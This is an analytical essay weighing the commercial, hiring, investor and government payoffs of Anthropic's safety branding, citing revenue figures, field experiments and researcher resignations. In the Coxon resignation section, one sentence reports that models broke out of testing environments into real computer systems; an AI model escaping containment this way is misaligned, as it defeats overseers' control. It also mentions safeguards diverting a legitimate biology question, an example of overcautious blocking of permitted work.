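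A bank that buys an AI model can want at least four kinds of safety. It wants a reliable model that follows instructions and doesn't invent account balances. It wants its customers' records to stay private. It wants to comply with the law and to know who is liable when something goes wrong, which becomes harder once AI agents act on its behalf. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it was unclear when an agent's actions could legally bind the organization using it. Finally, the bank's directors may hope that nobody builds an AI that causes a catastrophe.

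The bank has good reason to pay for the first three because it gets the benefit itself, but even directors who are frightened of AI have little commercial reason to pay extra for a lab's work on catastrophic risk. If the bank moved a $10 million contract to the lab it considers least likely to cause a disaster, the move would barely change the odds of one, because the contract is a tiny part of any large lab's revenue. The bank would also share any added protection with everyone else, including a competitor that chose the cheaper model.

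Most of Kahn's examples concern the first three kinds. Nick Johnston, who runs technology partnerships at Salesforce, said customers in finance and health care had pressed his company to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure. Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's business in the Americas, said many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they asked.

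Anthropic can reply that the same research serves both purposes. For example, it uses separate AI models to screen users' prompts and Claude's answers. This makes it harder to extract instructions for a bioweapon, but it can also stop a company's chatbot from revealing secrets or producing hate speech. The reply is persuasive where the purposes overlap, because a customer can fund safety work without caring about catastrophe. But the purposes can conflict, as when Fable 5's safeguards send a legitimate biology question to a weaker model, and Anthropic then has to choose between the customer's idea of safety and its own.

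### What revenue can show

In its S-1, Anthropic warned investors of harm to its business if the perception of its "safety-focused positioning" eroded. It also warned that the dispute with the Pentagon could damage its reputation however the courts ruled. Nolan reports that, according to the filing, customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

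These warnings show that Anthropic's lawyers thought the brand might matter to sales but, like most risk disclosures, they don't show how much.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Franzen gives the earlier figure more exactly as $1.16 billion, which makes the increase about fourteenfold. Anthropic had branded itself around safety since 2021, so the brand alone can't explain why sales rose so sharply when they did. The brand might still have helped once the models were good enough, since a company's reputation can sway buyers only if they are already considering its product.

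Kahn found several customers who had chosen Claude for its performance. Figma, a design software company, had built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models but picked Claude for a tool that turns written instructions into working apps, because it was impressed by the code Claude generated. Novo Nordisk, the drug company, tested many models before building a system around Claude that cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 10 to 15 minutes. Microsoft used only OpenAI's models in its office software until it found that Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Microsoft's choice is the strongest evidence of the three, because it had invested heavily in OpenAI and so had a financial reason to prefer OpenAI's models.

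The third quarter of 2026 offers a rough test, because customers thought Anthropic's models had weakened relative to the competition. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* puts first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion. That leaves about $11.5 billion of the first-half total for the second quarter, an increase of roughly 140%. Growth fell to the 45% already mentioned in the third quarter. The company was still calling itself careful, so the timing fits an explanation based on model quality. Mowshowitz also lists data retention problems with Fable among the causes, and data handling is one of the kinds of safety that businesses pay for.

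But revenue grew by more than $5 billion in a quarter when customers were disappointed. Brand loyalty could be part of the reason, as could long contracts, the difficulty of switching, or the growth of the whole market. The totals aren't enough to tell which of these mattered.

Anthropic also told investors that model versions released in the previous six months had brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. The figure shows that Anthropic needs a steady supply of competitive models, but it doesn't show whether customers stayed for the models' capability or because they trusted the company. If a hospital stayed with Anthropic out of trust and moved to each new model as it came out, all of its spending would count toward the 80%. Determining why customers stayed would require data on how many left when a rival's model was better, and for which rival.

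The Pentagon dispute is another test of the warnings in the S-1. It became public in February, and revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. Some customers may have left or postponed a purchase, but too few to show in the total. Sales were already accelerating before the dispute, so the increase isn't evidence that businesses rewarded Anthropic for its stand. The Next Web reports that annualized revenue rose from $4 billion in July 2025 to more than $9 billion by January 2026.

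Cost may threaten these sales more than any loss of reputation. Axios reports that one company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential". Rob Thomas, IBM's chief commercial officer, had expressed a similar concern to Kahn about a coding tool that IBM built partly on Claude. He thought the tool would have disappointed users without Anthropic, but would probably have cost too much with Claude alone. Neither executive described customers who would pay more for an ethical supplier.

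### Consumers, advertisements and the February surge

Consumers have had less reason than businesses to study AI suppliers, and in late 2025 most of them used ChatGPT. Kahn put its audience at 800 million people a week, compared with tens of millions of individual users for Claude. ChatGPT had a long head start, so the gap is weak evidence about how much consumers care about ethics, but it shows that a safety brand had not been enough to win a mass audience.

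Anthropic tried a different ethical message in February 2026, after OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. Anthropic bought Super Bowl commercials that mocked the idea and promised to keep Claude free of ads. Amodei had already made the argument behind the campaign to Kahn, saying that companies that rely on advertising have an incentive to make their products addictive, and that selling to businesses brings a lab's incentives closer to its customers' interests. Sam Altman called the commercials dishonest and said that OpenAI would not run ads in the way they showed.

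Claude's daily users rose 11% after the game, compared with 2.7% for ChatGPT, according to figures from the bank BNP Paribas reported by CNBC. The commercials probably helped, but Anthropic had also released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, three days before the game. Any Super Bowl commercial might also have helped a product that many viewers had never heard of. Anyone could check the promise by opening Claude, which was an advantage over most safety claims.

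A larger surge followed Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon at the end of February. TechCrunch reported that Claude had been just outside the 100 most downloaded free iPhone apps in the United States at the end of January. It spent most of February in the top 20 and reached first place on February 28, the day after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic said that sign-ups had set a record every day that week and that paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year.

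This is probably the best evidence that an ethical stand has won Anthropic customers, because the final climb came within days of the news and no new model explains it. But the climb into the top 20 came before the break with the government, so the doubling of subscribers over two months can't all be due to the dispute. Some of the new users were also leaving OpenAI in protest at its agreement with the Pentagon. The new users were responding to a costly refusal to allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which has little to do with the extinction risks in Anthropic's essays.

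People can download an app for free, so downloads don't show whether they would pay for ethics. Field experiments in shops have tested this more directly. In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (2015), Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira varied the labels on bulk coffee in an American grocery chain. Sales of the two most popular coffees rose by almost 10% when they carried a Fair Trade label instead of a neutral one. The researchers then raised the prices of the labeled coffees and found that only some shoppers would pay more. Sales of the more expensive coffee held steady after an 8% increase, but sales of the cheaper one fell 30% after a 9% increase.

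In an experiment by Hiscox and Nicholas Smyth in a New York home furnishings store, labels describing good working conditions raised sales of the goods that carried them, and sales rose further when the store charged 10–20% more for those goods. The higher price may have made the claim more believable, which would fit the theory of costly signals, or shoppers may have taken the price as a sign of quality.

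Both experiments changed the label but not the product, and the AI evidence lacks a test like this. They are still an imperfect guide to AI, because two AI models may differ greatly in how well they write software, while two bags of coffee can taste so similar that a label can easily decide between them. The coffee result suggests that a safety brand would matter most when rival models are about equally good and cost about the same. As models converge in quality, the brand could become more valuable to Anthropic, but so could a lower price.

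### What investors paid for

Anthropic had warned investors of catastrophe in its S-1, and Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reports that the offering still raised $93.5 billion once the underwriters had bought additional shares. The warnings did not prevent a record sale, but nobody knows what price the shares would have fetched without them.

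A share price reflects everything investors expect of a company, including its sales, costs and competitors, so its level is very weak evidence of a brand's value. A sudden change on the day of safety news could be better evidence, but Anthropic's share price swung sharply in its first two weeks of trading whether or not there was safety news.

| Date (2026) | Share price | What else was happening |
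|---|---|---|
| November 19, open | $111.50 | First trades, 34% above the offer price of $83 |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | US share indexes at seven-month lows |
| November 24, before the open | $82.59 | A broad sell-off of technology shares |
| November 27, close | about $91.88 | A rise of 11% in one day, with an index entry approaching |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | The training delay, the index entry and a rising market |

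It is hard to attribute the first-day gain to the brand or to any other single cause. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the market fell that day, which makes the gain more impressive. But the shares lost all of it within three trading days, even though Anthropic was still emphasizing its commitment to safety just as much. Reuters linked the fall to the technology sell-off and to doubts about the cost of computing infrastructure.

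The 15.9% rise on November 30, when Anthropic announced its training delay, has another explanation besides bargain hunting and the encryption news. MSCI, which compiles widely used share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day. Funds that copy an index have to buy the shares added to it, whatever they think of the company, and many do so near the time of the addition. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that such funds might buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

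EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that the shares were also up more than 3% before the open on Monday, after rising 11% on Friday, and linked both rises to the index. Only about 7 points of the day's rise had come by the open, so more than half of it came later, as the index entry approached.

Economists usually handle this problem by subtracting the market's movement from the company's. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), which leaves about 14 percentage points to explain. They would then ask whether 14 points is unusual for the company. November 30 was only Anthropic's seventh day of trading, and the shares had risen almost as much on the previous trading day without any announcement of a delay.

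Even a clearly positive response from investors would be ambiguous. They might admire caution, or they might think that six weeks would cost little and that better security would protect Anthropic's most valuable property, its model weights. They seem to have reacted to ordinary business news in an ordinary way. When the third-quarter figures came out, before the listing, Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that Anthropic's value fell only about 4%, because traders already knew its models had been struggling against the competition.

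Later prices are also hard to interpret. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that the company will join that index on December 21, which will require another group of funds to buy its shares. Up to 303 million previously restricted shares and other securities may come onto the market on December 15, which could lower the price. If Anthropic extends the delay in January, on a day without an index change, the price response will be a better test of how investors value caution.

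## Hiring, retention and public resignations

Relatively few people know how to train a frontier model, so every leading lab has to care what those people think of it. A lab that presents itself as more careful than its rivals hopes they will accept lower pay and stay longer. But researchers who lose faith in a lab such as Anthropic can join a rival and tell the public why.

Suppose a researcher earns w at her lab, could earn v elsewhere, and values working for a mission she believes in at m, all in dollars a year. She stays as long as

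w + m > v.

If a lab pays an employee $1.2 million, a rival offers her $1.5 million and the lab's mission is worth $400,000 to her, she stays, and the lab saves the $300,000 it would have needed to match the offer. If she later decides that the lab is no more careful than the rival, the value she places on its mission falls to zero and she leaves. If she decides that the lab is endangering people, that value becomes negative, and even matching the offer may not keep her. A colleague who came for the money costs the full $1.5 million from the start, but he won't resign over a skipped safety test.

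### Experiments with employers' good works

Economists have tested part of this by hiring people for real short-term jobs and telling only some of them about the employer's good works. For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) recruited 500 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short, low-paid tasks, and kept 434 after removing duplicates and careless answers. Most read about the company's gifts to charity, while a control group did not. Each then named the lowest payment they would take for a one-minute task. A randomly chosen payment decided who got the work, so nobody gained by exaggerating.

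The control group asked for 15.8 cents on average and the others for 14.0, a gap of 11%. The difference is only marginally significant, so it could be due to chance. The effect was clearer among workers with perfect ratings from past employers. They normally asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the charity message removed about 6 cents of that premium.

Burbano found a much larger effect on Elance, where freelancers bid for bigger jobs. Working with a real start-up, she told some of the 79 bidders that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. Their bids averaged $73, 44% less than the control group's $131. A few very high bids in the control group account for part of this gap, which fell to about $33 when Burbano excluded the highest and lowest 2% of bids and adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The message also promised excellent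 service to customers, which may have affected the bids too.

The start-up had only stated an aim, as any company could, and people still offered to work for less. Workers evidently respond to unproven claims, at least in a job that ends before they can find out whether the claims are true. Their reasons may also be partly self-interested. In a survey after the Mechanical Turk task, the workers who had asked for less tended to be those who took the donations as a sign that the employer would treat its workers well. If AI researchers think the same way, some of them choose a careful lab partly because they expect it to deal honestly with them, and unfair contract terms could hurt the lab as much as a neglected safety test.

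Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a data-entry company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 people answered the same short advertisement. Each then received an email offering either $11 or $15 an hour, and some of the emails had four extra sentences about charitable clients that the company served at cost. Those sentences increased the share who applied by about a quarter, while the higher wage increased it by about a third.

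The applicants the sentences attracted also worked faster and more accurately, and the economists estimated that each unit of their output cost the company about 25% less. On alternate days, all the employees saw a notice that the day's client was a nonprofit. On those days they produced more per hour and took fewer breaks, with no sign of lower quality. The design separates a good reputation's effect on who applies from its effect on people already working there, which nobody has done for an AI lab.

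In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2017) employed more than 3,000 workers and found that 20% more of them shirked their main duty when the employer introduced socially responsible practices. The version published in 2021 reports a figure of 24%, based on more than 1,500 workers. List and Momeni suspect moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good in one way allow themselves to behave worse in another.

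Supervision might explain why one group of workers improved and the other got worse. The data-entry company's software logged people out after two idle minutes, and the economists checked each answer against what other workers had entered for the same picture. Much safety research is harder to monitor than data entry. This is a guess, but moral licensing therefore seems a real risk at a lab whose staff feel they already did the responsible thing by joining.

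The jobs in these experiments were small, and the employers' good deeds had little to do with the work. At an AI lab, the mission concerns the product, and staff have years to find out whether the company meant what it said. None of the experiments tested how workers react when they find out that their employer was insincere.

### Which labs keep their researchers

The newest figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at 10 companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 22 such people in 2025 for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

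Growth explains much of the difference. A lab that more than doubles in size every year must hire many people for each one who leaves, however unhappy its staff are. The last column below shows what the ratios would be if every lab lost 10% of its starting staff in a year and grew at the average rate Zeki gives.

| Lab | Hires per departure | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Hires per departure if 10% left |
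|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 16 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 4 |

Growth alone would put Anthropic well ahead, but a gap remains after accounting for it. Working backwards from the same figures gives a loss of about 7% of starting research staff at Anthropic in 2025 and about 21% at OpenAI. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years. A company with many recent hires should also lose fewer people, since many of them are waiting for their first shares to vest (become theirs to keep).

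People leaving DeepMind don't seem to choose their next employer mainly on safety. Over the previous 12 months, 25% of them went to Anthropic, but 21% went to Meta, which has never branded itself around caution. The reasons current and former employees gave Nolan include large cash offers, frustration at Google's place in the AI race, and shares in companies about to go public. Zeki also points to DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing research. One former engineer said that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and then had to build products for Google. This fits the mechanism well, though the mission these people cared about was science rather than safety.

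Anthropic became known for retaining staff through older figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire. Using LinkedIn profiles, SignalFire (2025) found that 80% of Anthropic employees hired at least two years earlier had stayed through their second year. DeepMind kept 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Anthropic led DeepMind by only two percentage points, so OpenAI's lower retention is the more striking result. LinkedIn profiles don't show why people stayed. Labs were also using very high pay and strict noncompete agreements to keep researchers, according to Fortune (2025), so some employees may have stayed for those reasons rather than because they liked their jobs.

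SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. It credited Anthropic's culture of autonomy and open debate, its lack of title politics and developers' liking for Claude, and did not list safety as a reason. Some engineers may value open debate because it lets them argue about safety, but a lab could offer autonomy and open debate without branding itself around safety.

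The closest thing to a test of whether Anthropic's staff would give up money to stay came in the summer of 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg was making personal offers to researchers at several labs. According to OODA Loop, Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's highest offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally good engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, and he said that people were staying anyway. This is what we would expect if a safety brand helps a company keep staff who could earn more elsewhere. But Anthropic's staff also held shares in a company whose value was rising fast, so some of them may have been choosing the better-paid job.

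### Screening for belief

Employees' shares now make it harder for Anthropic to judge their motives. Before the company's listing, Fore (2026) wrote that it would create unprecedented wealth for employees and that this prospect worried the company's leaders. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Every candidate must pass a "culture interview", in which one applicant was asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero.

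The question requires a candidate to put a figure on m, but the answer commits them to nothing. Someone who wants the money can say the mission matters more, and some applicants pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews at AI companies. One anonymous applicant admitted he would not be happy about losing everything, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. If that is typical, the question may lead a company to reject honest people and hire well-prepared ones. Anthropic's refusal to negotiate offers is probably a better filter, because a candidate with a higher offer elsewhere has to give up money to accept.

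A strong mission doesn't guarantee loyalty, even among executives. Safe Superintelligence was focused solely on the goal in its name, but it lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) adds that researchers also care about computing power, influence over what a lab builds and freedom to pursue their own technical ideas. Some want to earn as much as possible now because they expect AI to take over much of their work.

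### OpenAI's losses and its exit agreements

Anthropic's seven founders judged OpenAI, then a nonprofit, by the mission that had attracted them, and left. They harmed OpenAI more by building a competitor than they could have by criticizing it. They may also have had other reasons to leave, since they had personal conflicts with Sam Altman and founding a company can make people far richer than working for one.

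The 2024 departures are clearer because OpenAI had made a specific promise. In July 2023 it set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and it pledged the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had come second to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic within the month. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic too in August, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment.

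Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign its exit agreement, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. In May, Vox revealed the terms. Departing employees had to promise never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed, and those who refused or broke the promise could lose shares that had already vested.

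Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature on them that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days, OpenAI began releasing former employees from the promise. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop using such agreements and to let staff warn the public about risks.

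Outsiders could have taken years of quiet departures from OpenAI to mean that people left satisfied, when some had signed agreements not to criticize the company. Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included similar promises. He wrote that the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

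### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he thought both cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. That summer, both companies had announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems.

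According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought both labs' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the danger and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Coxon also objected to private companies making this decision for everyone else.

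The next day, Coxon told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said there was sometimes what felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. These are a researcher's judgments about incentives, not allegations that Anthropic broke a particular promise. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and had seen much more of OpenAI.

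His departure cost him money. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any shares vest, and he left two months short of that, with a record listing expected. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned OpenAI shares, which might have given him a reason to hurt its main rival, but he made the same accusation against both companies in one sentence. He also said that he was leaving the industry, probably a larger sacrifice than the shares. These sacrifices suggest that he wanted more than attention.

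Coxon's sacrifice makes it more credible that he believed what he wrote, including his claim that AI researchers' fear of extinction is "not a marketing stunt". It is weaker evidence that he was right about how the labs will behave.

Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, began his reply the next day with "Jacob is correct here" and estimated the risk of extinction at more than 10%. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. The company itself responded by pointing to its tests for dangerous abilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, City AM reported in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon far more than not, but he then set out a plan in which Anthropic would keep building.

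### Other departures in 2025 and 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left the company with a public warning before Coxon did. His resignation letter, from February 2026, was full of poetry. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports that he described repeated pressure on employees to set aside their core values. He also warned of several interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. He named no decision that Anthropic had got wrong, so outsiders could do little with the letter.

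The researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI that month over its plan to show advertisements in ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics hardware, left in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Both objected to particular decisions that readers could check.

Google's best-known departures of 2026 had little to do with safety, at least publicly. In June, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins, left for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, a leader of the Gemini project, left for OpenAI. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and an employee for 27 years, left in August with three well-known colleagues to start a company. Other Google researchers resigned over safety, according to Mills, though after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. The employee who resigned over Google's Pentagon agreement objected to how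 the military might use the company's models.

By April 2026, none of Elon Musk's 11 co-founders remained at xAI, according to TensorFeed, a little-known site. Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research, and others cited health or new projects. Former employees also complained to The Verge that xAI neglected safety. Anthropic kept its founders far better, with all seven still there at its listing. However, young companies lose founders for many reasons, and xAI's merger with SpaceX in February 2026 may have been one of them.

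### Whether the brand makes a resignation worse

A resignation over safety probably attracts more attention when the company has advertised its safety. Mills called Coxon's departure "particularly striking" because people saw Anthropic as more cautious than other labs. Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days. paddo puts that at 28 times the figure for Leike's resignation from OpenAI, which implies about 6 million views for Leike, although he was far more senior and his complaint was more specific.

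The comparison exaggerates the effect of the brand because the public was much more worried about AI in 2026 than in 2024, both labs were preparing to sell shares, and Hubinger's reply gave reporters a second story. Coxon's thread is a slightly better comparison because he made the same charge against two companies at once. The headlines named Anthropic, although he had spent most of his career at OpenAI. But Anthropic was the employer he had just left, and the headlines might well have named OpenAI if he had resigned from there instead.

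The attention the posts received does not necessarily mean they harmed Anthropic, which completed its record listing ten weeks later. The effect on recruitment could be larger, because the people who value the mission most are also the most likely to care about Coxon's warning. However, Zeki compiled its data before Coxon resigned, and nobody has yet published figures on whether more researchers left Anthropic, or turned it down, that autumn.

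The brand may even help Anthropic avoid losing researchers to competitors. When Leike and Schulman, two senior researchers, gave up on OpenAI, they moved to Anthropic, which promised to be more careful. Coxon had already made the same move, and when he found Anthropic unsatisfactory too, he left without joining another company. As long as worried researchers regard Anthropic as the most careful lab, those who become disillusioned with it have less reason to join a rival. If another lab took over that reputation, Anthropic would become as vulnerable to such losses as OpenAI was in 2024.

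### Open dissent as a signal

Some readers took Hubinger's and Amodei's replies as a sign of honesty, and Spence's argument partly supports them. Letting staff speak freely hurts a careless lab more than a careful one, because the careless lab's staff have worse things to reveal. A lab with a lot to hide should therefore be less willing to allow it.

Tolerating Hubinger's statement is evidence of Anthropic's commitment to safety only if the company had a real choice. Silencing him weeks before the listing would have drawn even worse press, so a careless company might have tolerated him too. His statement was also less damaging than it first appears, because he said that superintelligence is very dangerous and that Anthropic was doing its best, which is close to what the company already tells people. Tolerating an employee who revealed that Anthropic had hidden a failed safety test would be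 much stronger evidence.

An employer can also agree with critics on its staff in order to keep them. A critic's post excerpted on the Effective Altruism Forum page *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that Anthropic is under strong pressure to appear to follow its employees' values because it wants to retain them. That pressure is to be expected, but employees see more than the public does, and keeping up an appearance in front of 5,000 of them for years may be harder than doing some of what they want. Anthropic's training delay came less than three months after Coxon left. Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the fear of further resignations contributed.

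A written right to criticize the company is better evidence of openness to criticism than a friendly reply to one famous resignation, because the company grants it before knowing what anyone will say. In its October 2024 revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to use contracts that would discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. Anthropic can revise the policy again, but its employees would have a personal reason to notice if it dropped this promise.

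## Government goodwill and government retaliation

A government can help or hurt an AI lab more than any employee can, because it writes the rules the lab must follow, buys its products and can ban them. According to one argument, safety branding earns official goodwill because officials have to regulate a technology that the companies understand much better, so they need advice from someone they trust. A lab that shares their worries is a natural choice. It gets meetings and a say in the wording of laws, and officials may be lenient when it makes a mistake.

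A safety brand wins government goodwill only if the officials in power are worried about AI. Officials who think the dangers are exaggerated have no reason to reward a lab for talking about them, and may come to see it as an opponent. Goodwill also counts as a benefit of the brand only if officials treat the lab better than its large rivals.

### California, the testing institutes and Brussels

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic said it would support the bill only if legislators changed it, including by dropping a planned state agency and penalizing companies for disasters rather than for inadequate precautions. Legislators made many of these changes, and in an August letter Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits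 probably outweighed its costs. Lansing counts Anthropic as an opponent of SB 1047, which fits the July letter but not the August one. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Elon Musk supported it, though xAI had never marketed itself as cautious. Newsom vetoed the bill.

Anthropic therefore influenced the bill's wording, as the goodwill argument predicts. But its reputation may have mattered less than its offer. The bill's author needed a leading lab willing to say something favorable, and Anthropic had told him what it would require to do so.

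SB 53, the narrower law that followed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and penalizes some false statements about risk. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not, and had asked Newsom to treat labs as compliant if they had already signed up to European or federal arrangements. Both companies were already doing much of what the law requires, so Anthropic gave up little by endorsing it, and it got no better terms than OpenAI.

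The government testing institutes also treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike. In August 2024 both companies agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before release, and the American and British institutes tested models from both later that year. The Trump administration removed "safety" from the American institute's name in 2025, and both companies continued to work with it.

The European Commission made the most explicit offer of leniency. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and said that, for the first year, it would assume good faith if they had not yet met all their commitments. Any lab could get this leniency by signing, whatever its reputation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI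 signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

### The regulatory capture charge

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies bend rules, or the agency that enforces them, to their own advantage. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fear of AI. He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he thought was hurting startups.

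The charge makes economic sense because complying with a safety law costs a company roughly the same amount whatever its size. If compliance cost $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of that revenue on it, while a startup with $20 million would spend 10%. A large lab could frighten legislators into passing such a law, and the cost could drive its smaller competitors out of business.

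Amodei replied a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so the startup in this example would pay nothing, and a company just above that threshold would pay 0.4%. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. This is a good answer to the charge as Sacks made it, but it doesn't rule out a subtler kind of regulatory capture, in which a lab's own testing methods become the legal standard and competitors have to rebuild theirs to match.

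Amodei also listed the things on which Anthropic and the administration agreed, including the company's work for the military. One of their main disagreements had been over a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic's opposition to the ban put it at odds with the White House but was hardly partisan, since nearly every Republican senator had joined the 99 to 1 vote to drop it.

Of all the clashes between Anthropic and the administration, the dispute with Sacks was the one most clearly caused by the company's brand. Sacks objected to Anthropic's warnings and lobbying, and the company had not yet publicly refused any request. The dispute also did Anthropic the least harm, because no agency acted on what he said.

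### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had been a satisfied customer. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and that Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google and xAI won agreements of the same size that month, as OpenAI had in June, so Anthropic's reputation had neither kept it from winning the work nor earned it a larger agreement.

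The military's terms already allowed things that ordinary customers could not do, such as offensive cyber operations. The two prohibited uses were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

In the fall of 2025, during talks about a wider deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. It also argued that existing law did not account for how much surveillance AI makes possible, so a lawful use could still be dangerous. These were partly claims about a product's limits, which any supplier might make. But Anthropic also said that giving way would "erode the very purpose for which our company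 was founded", and Amodei was publishing essays and giving interviews on the same subject. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. That would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, although the supply-chain designation would have labeled it a danger.

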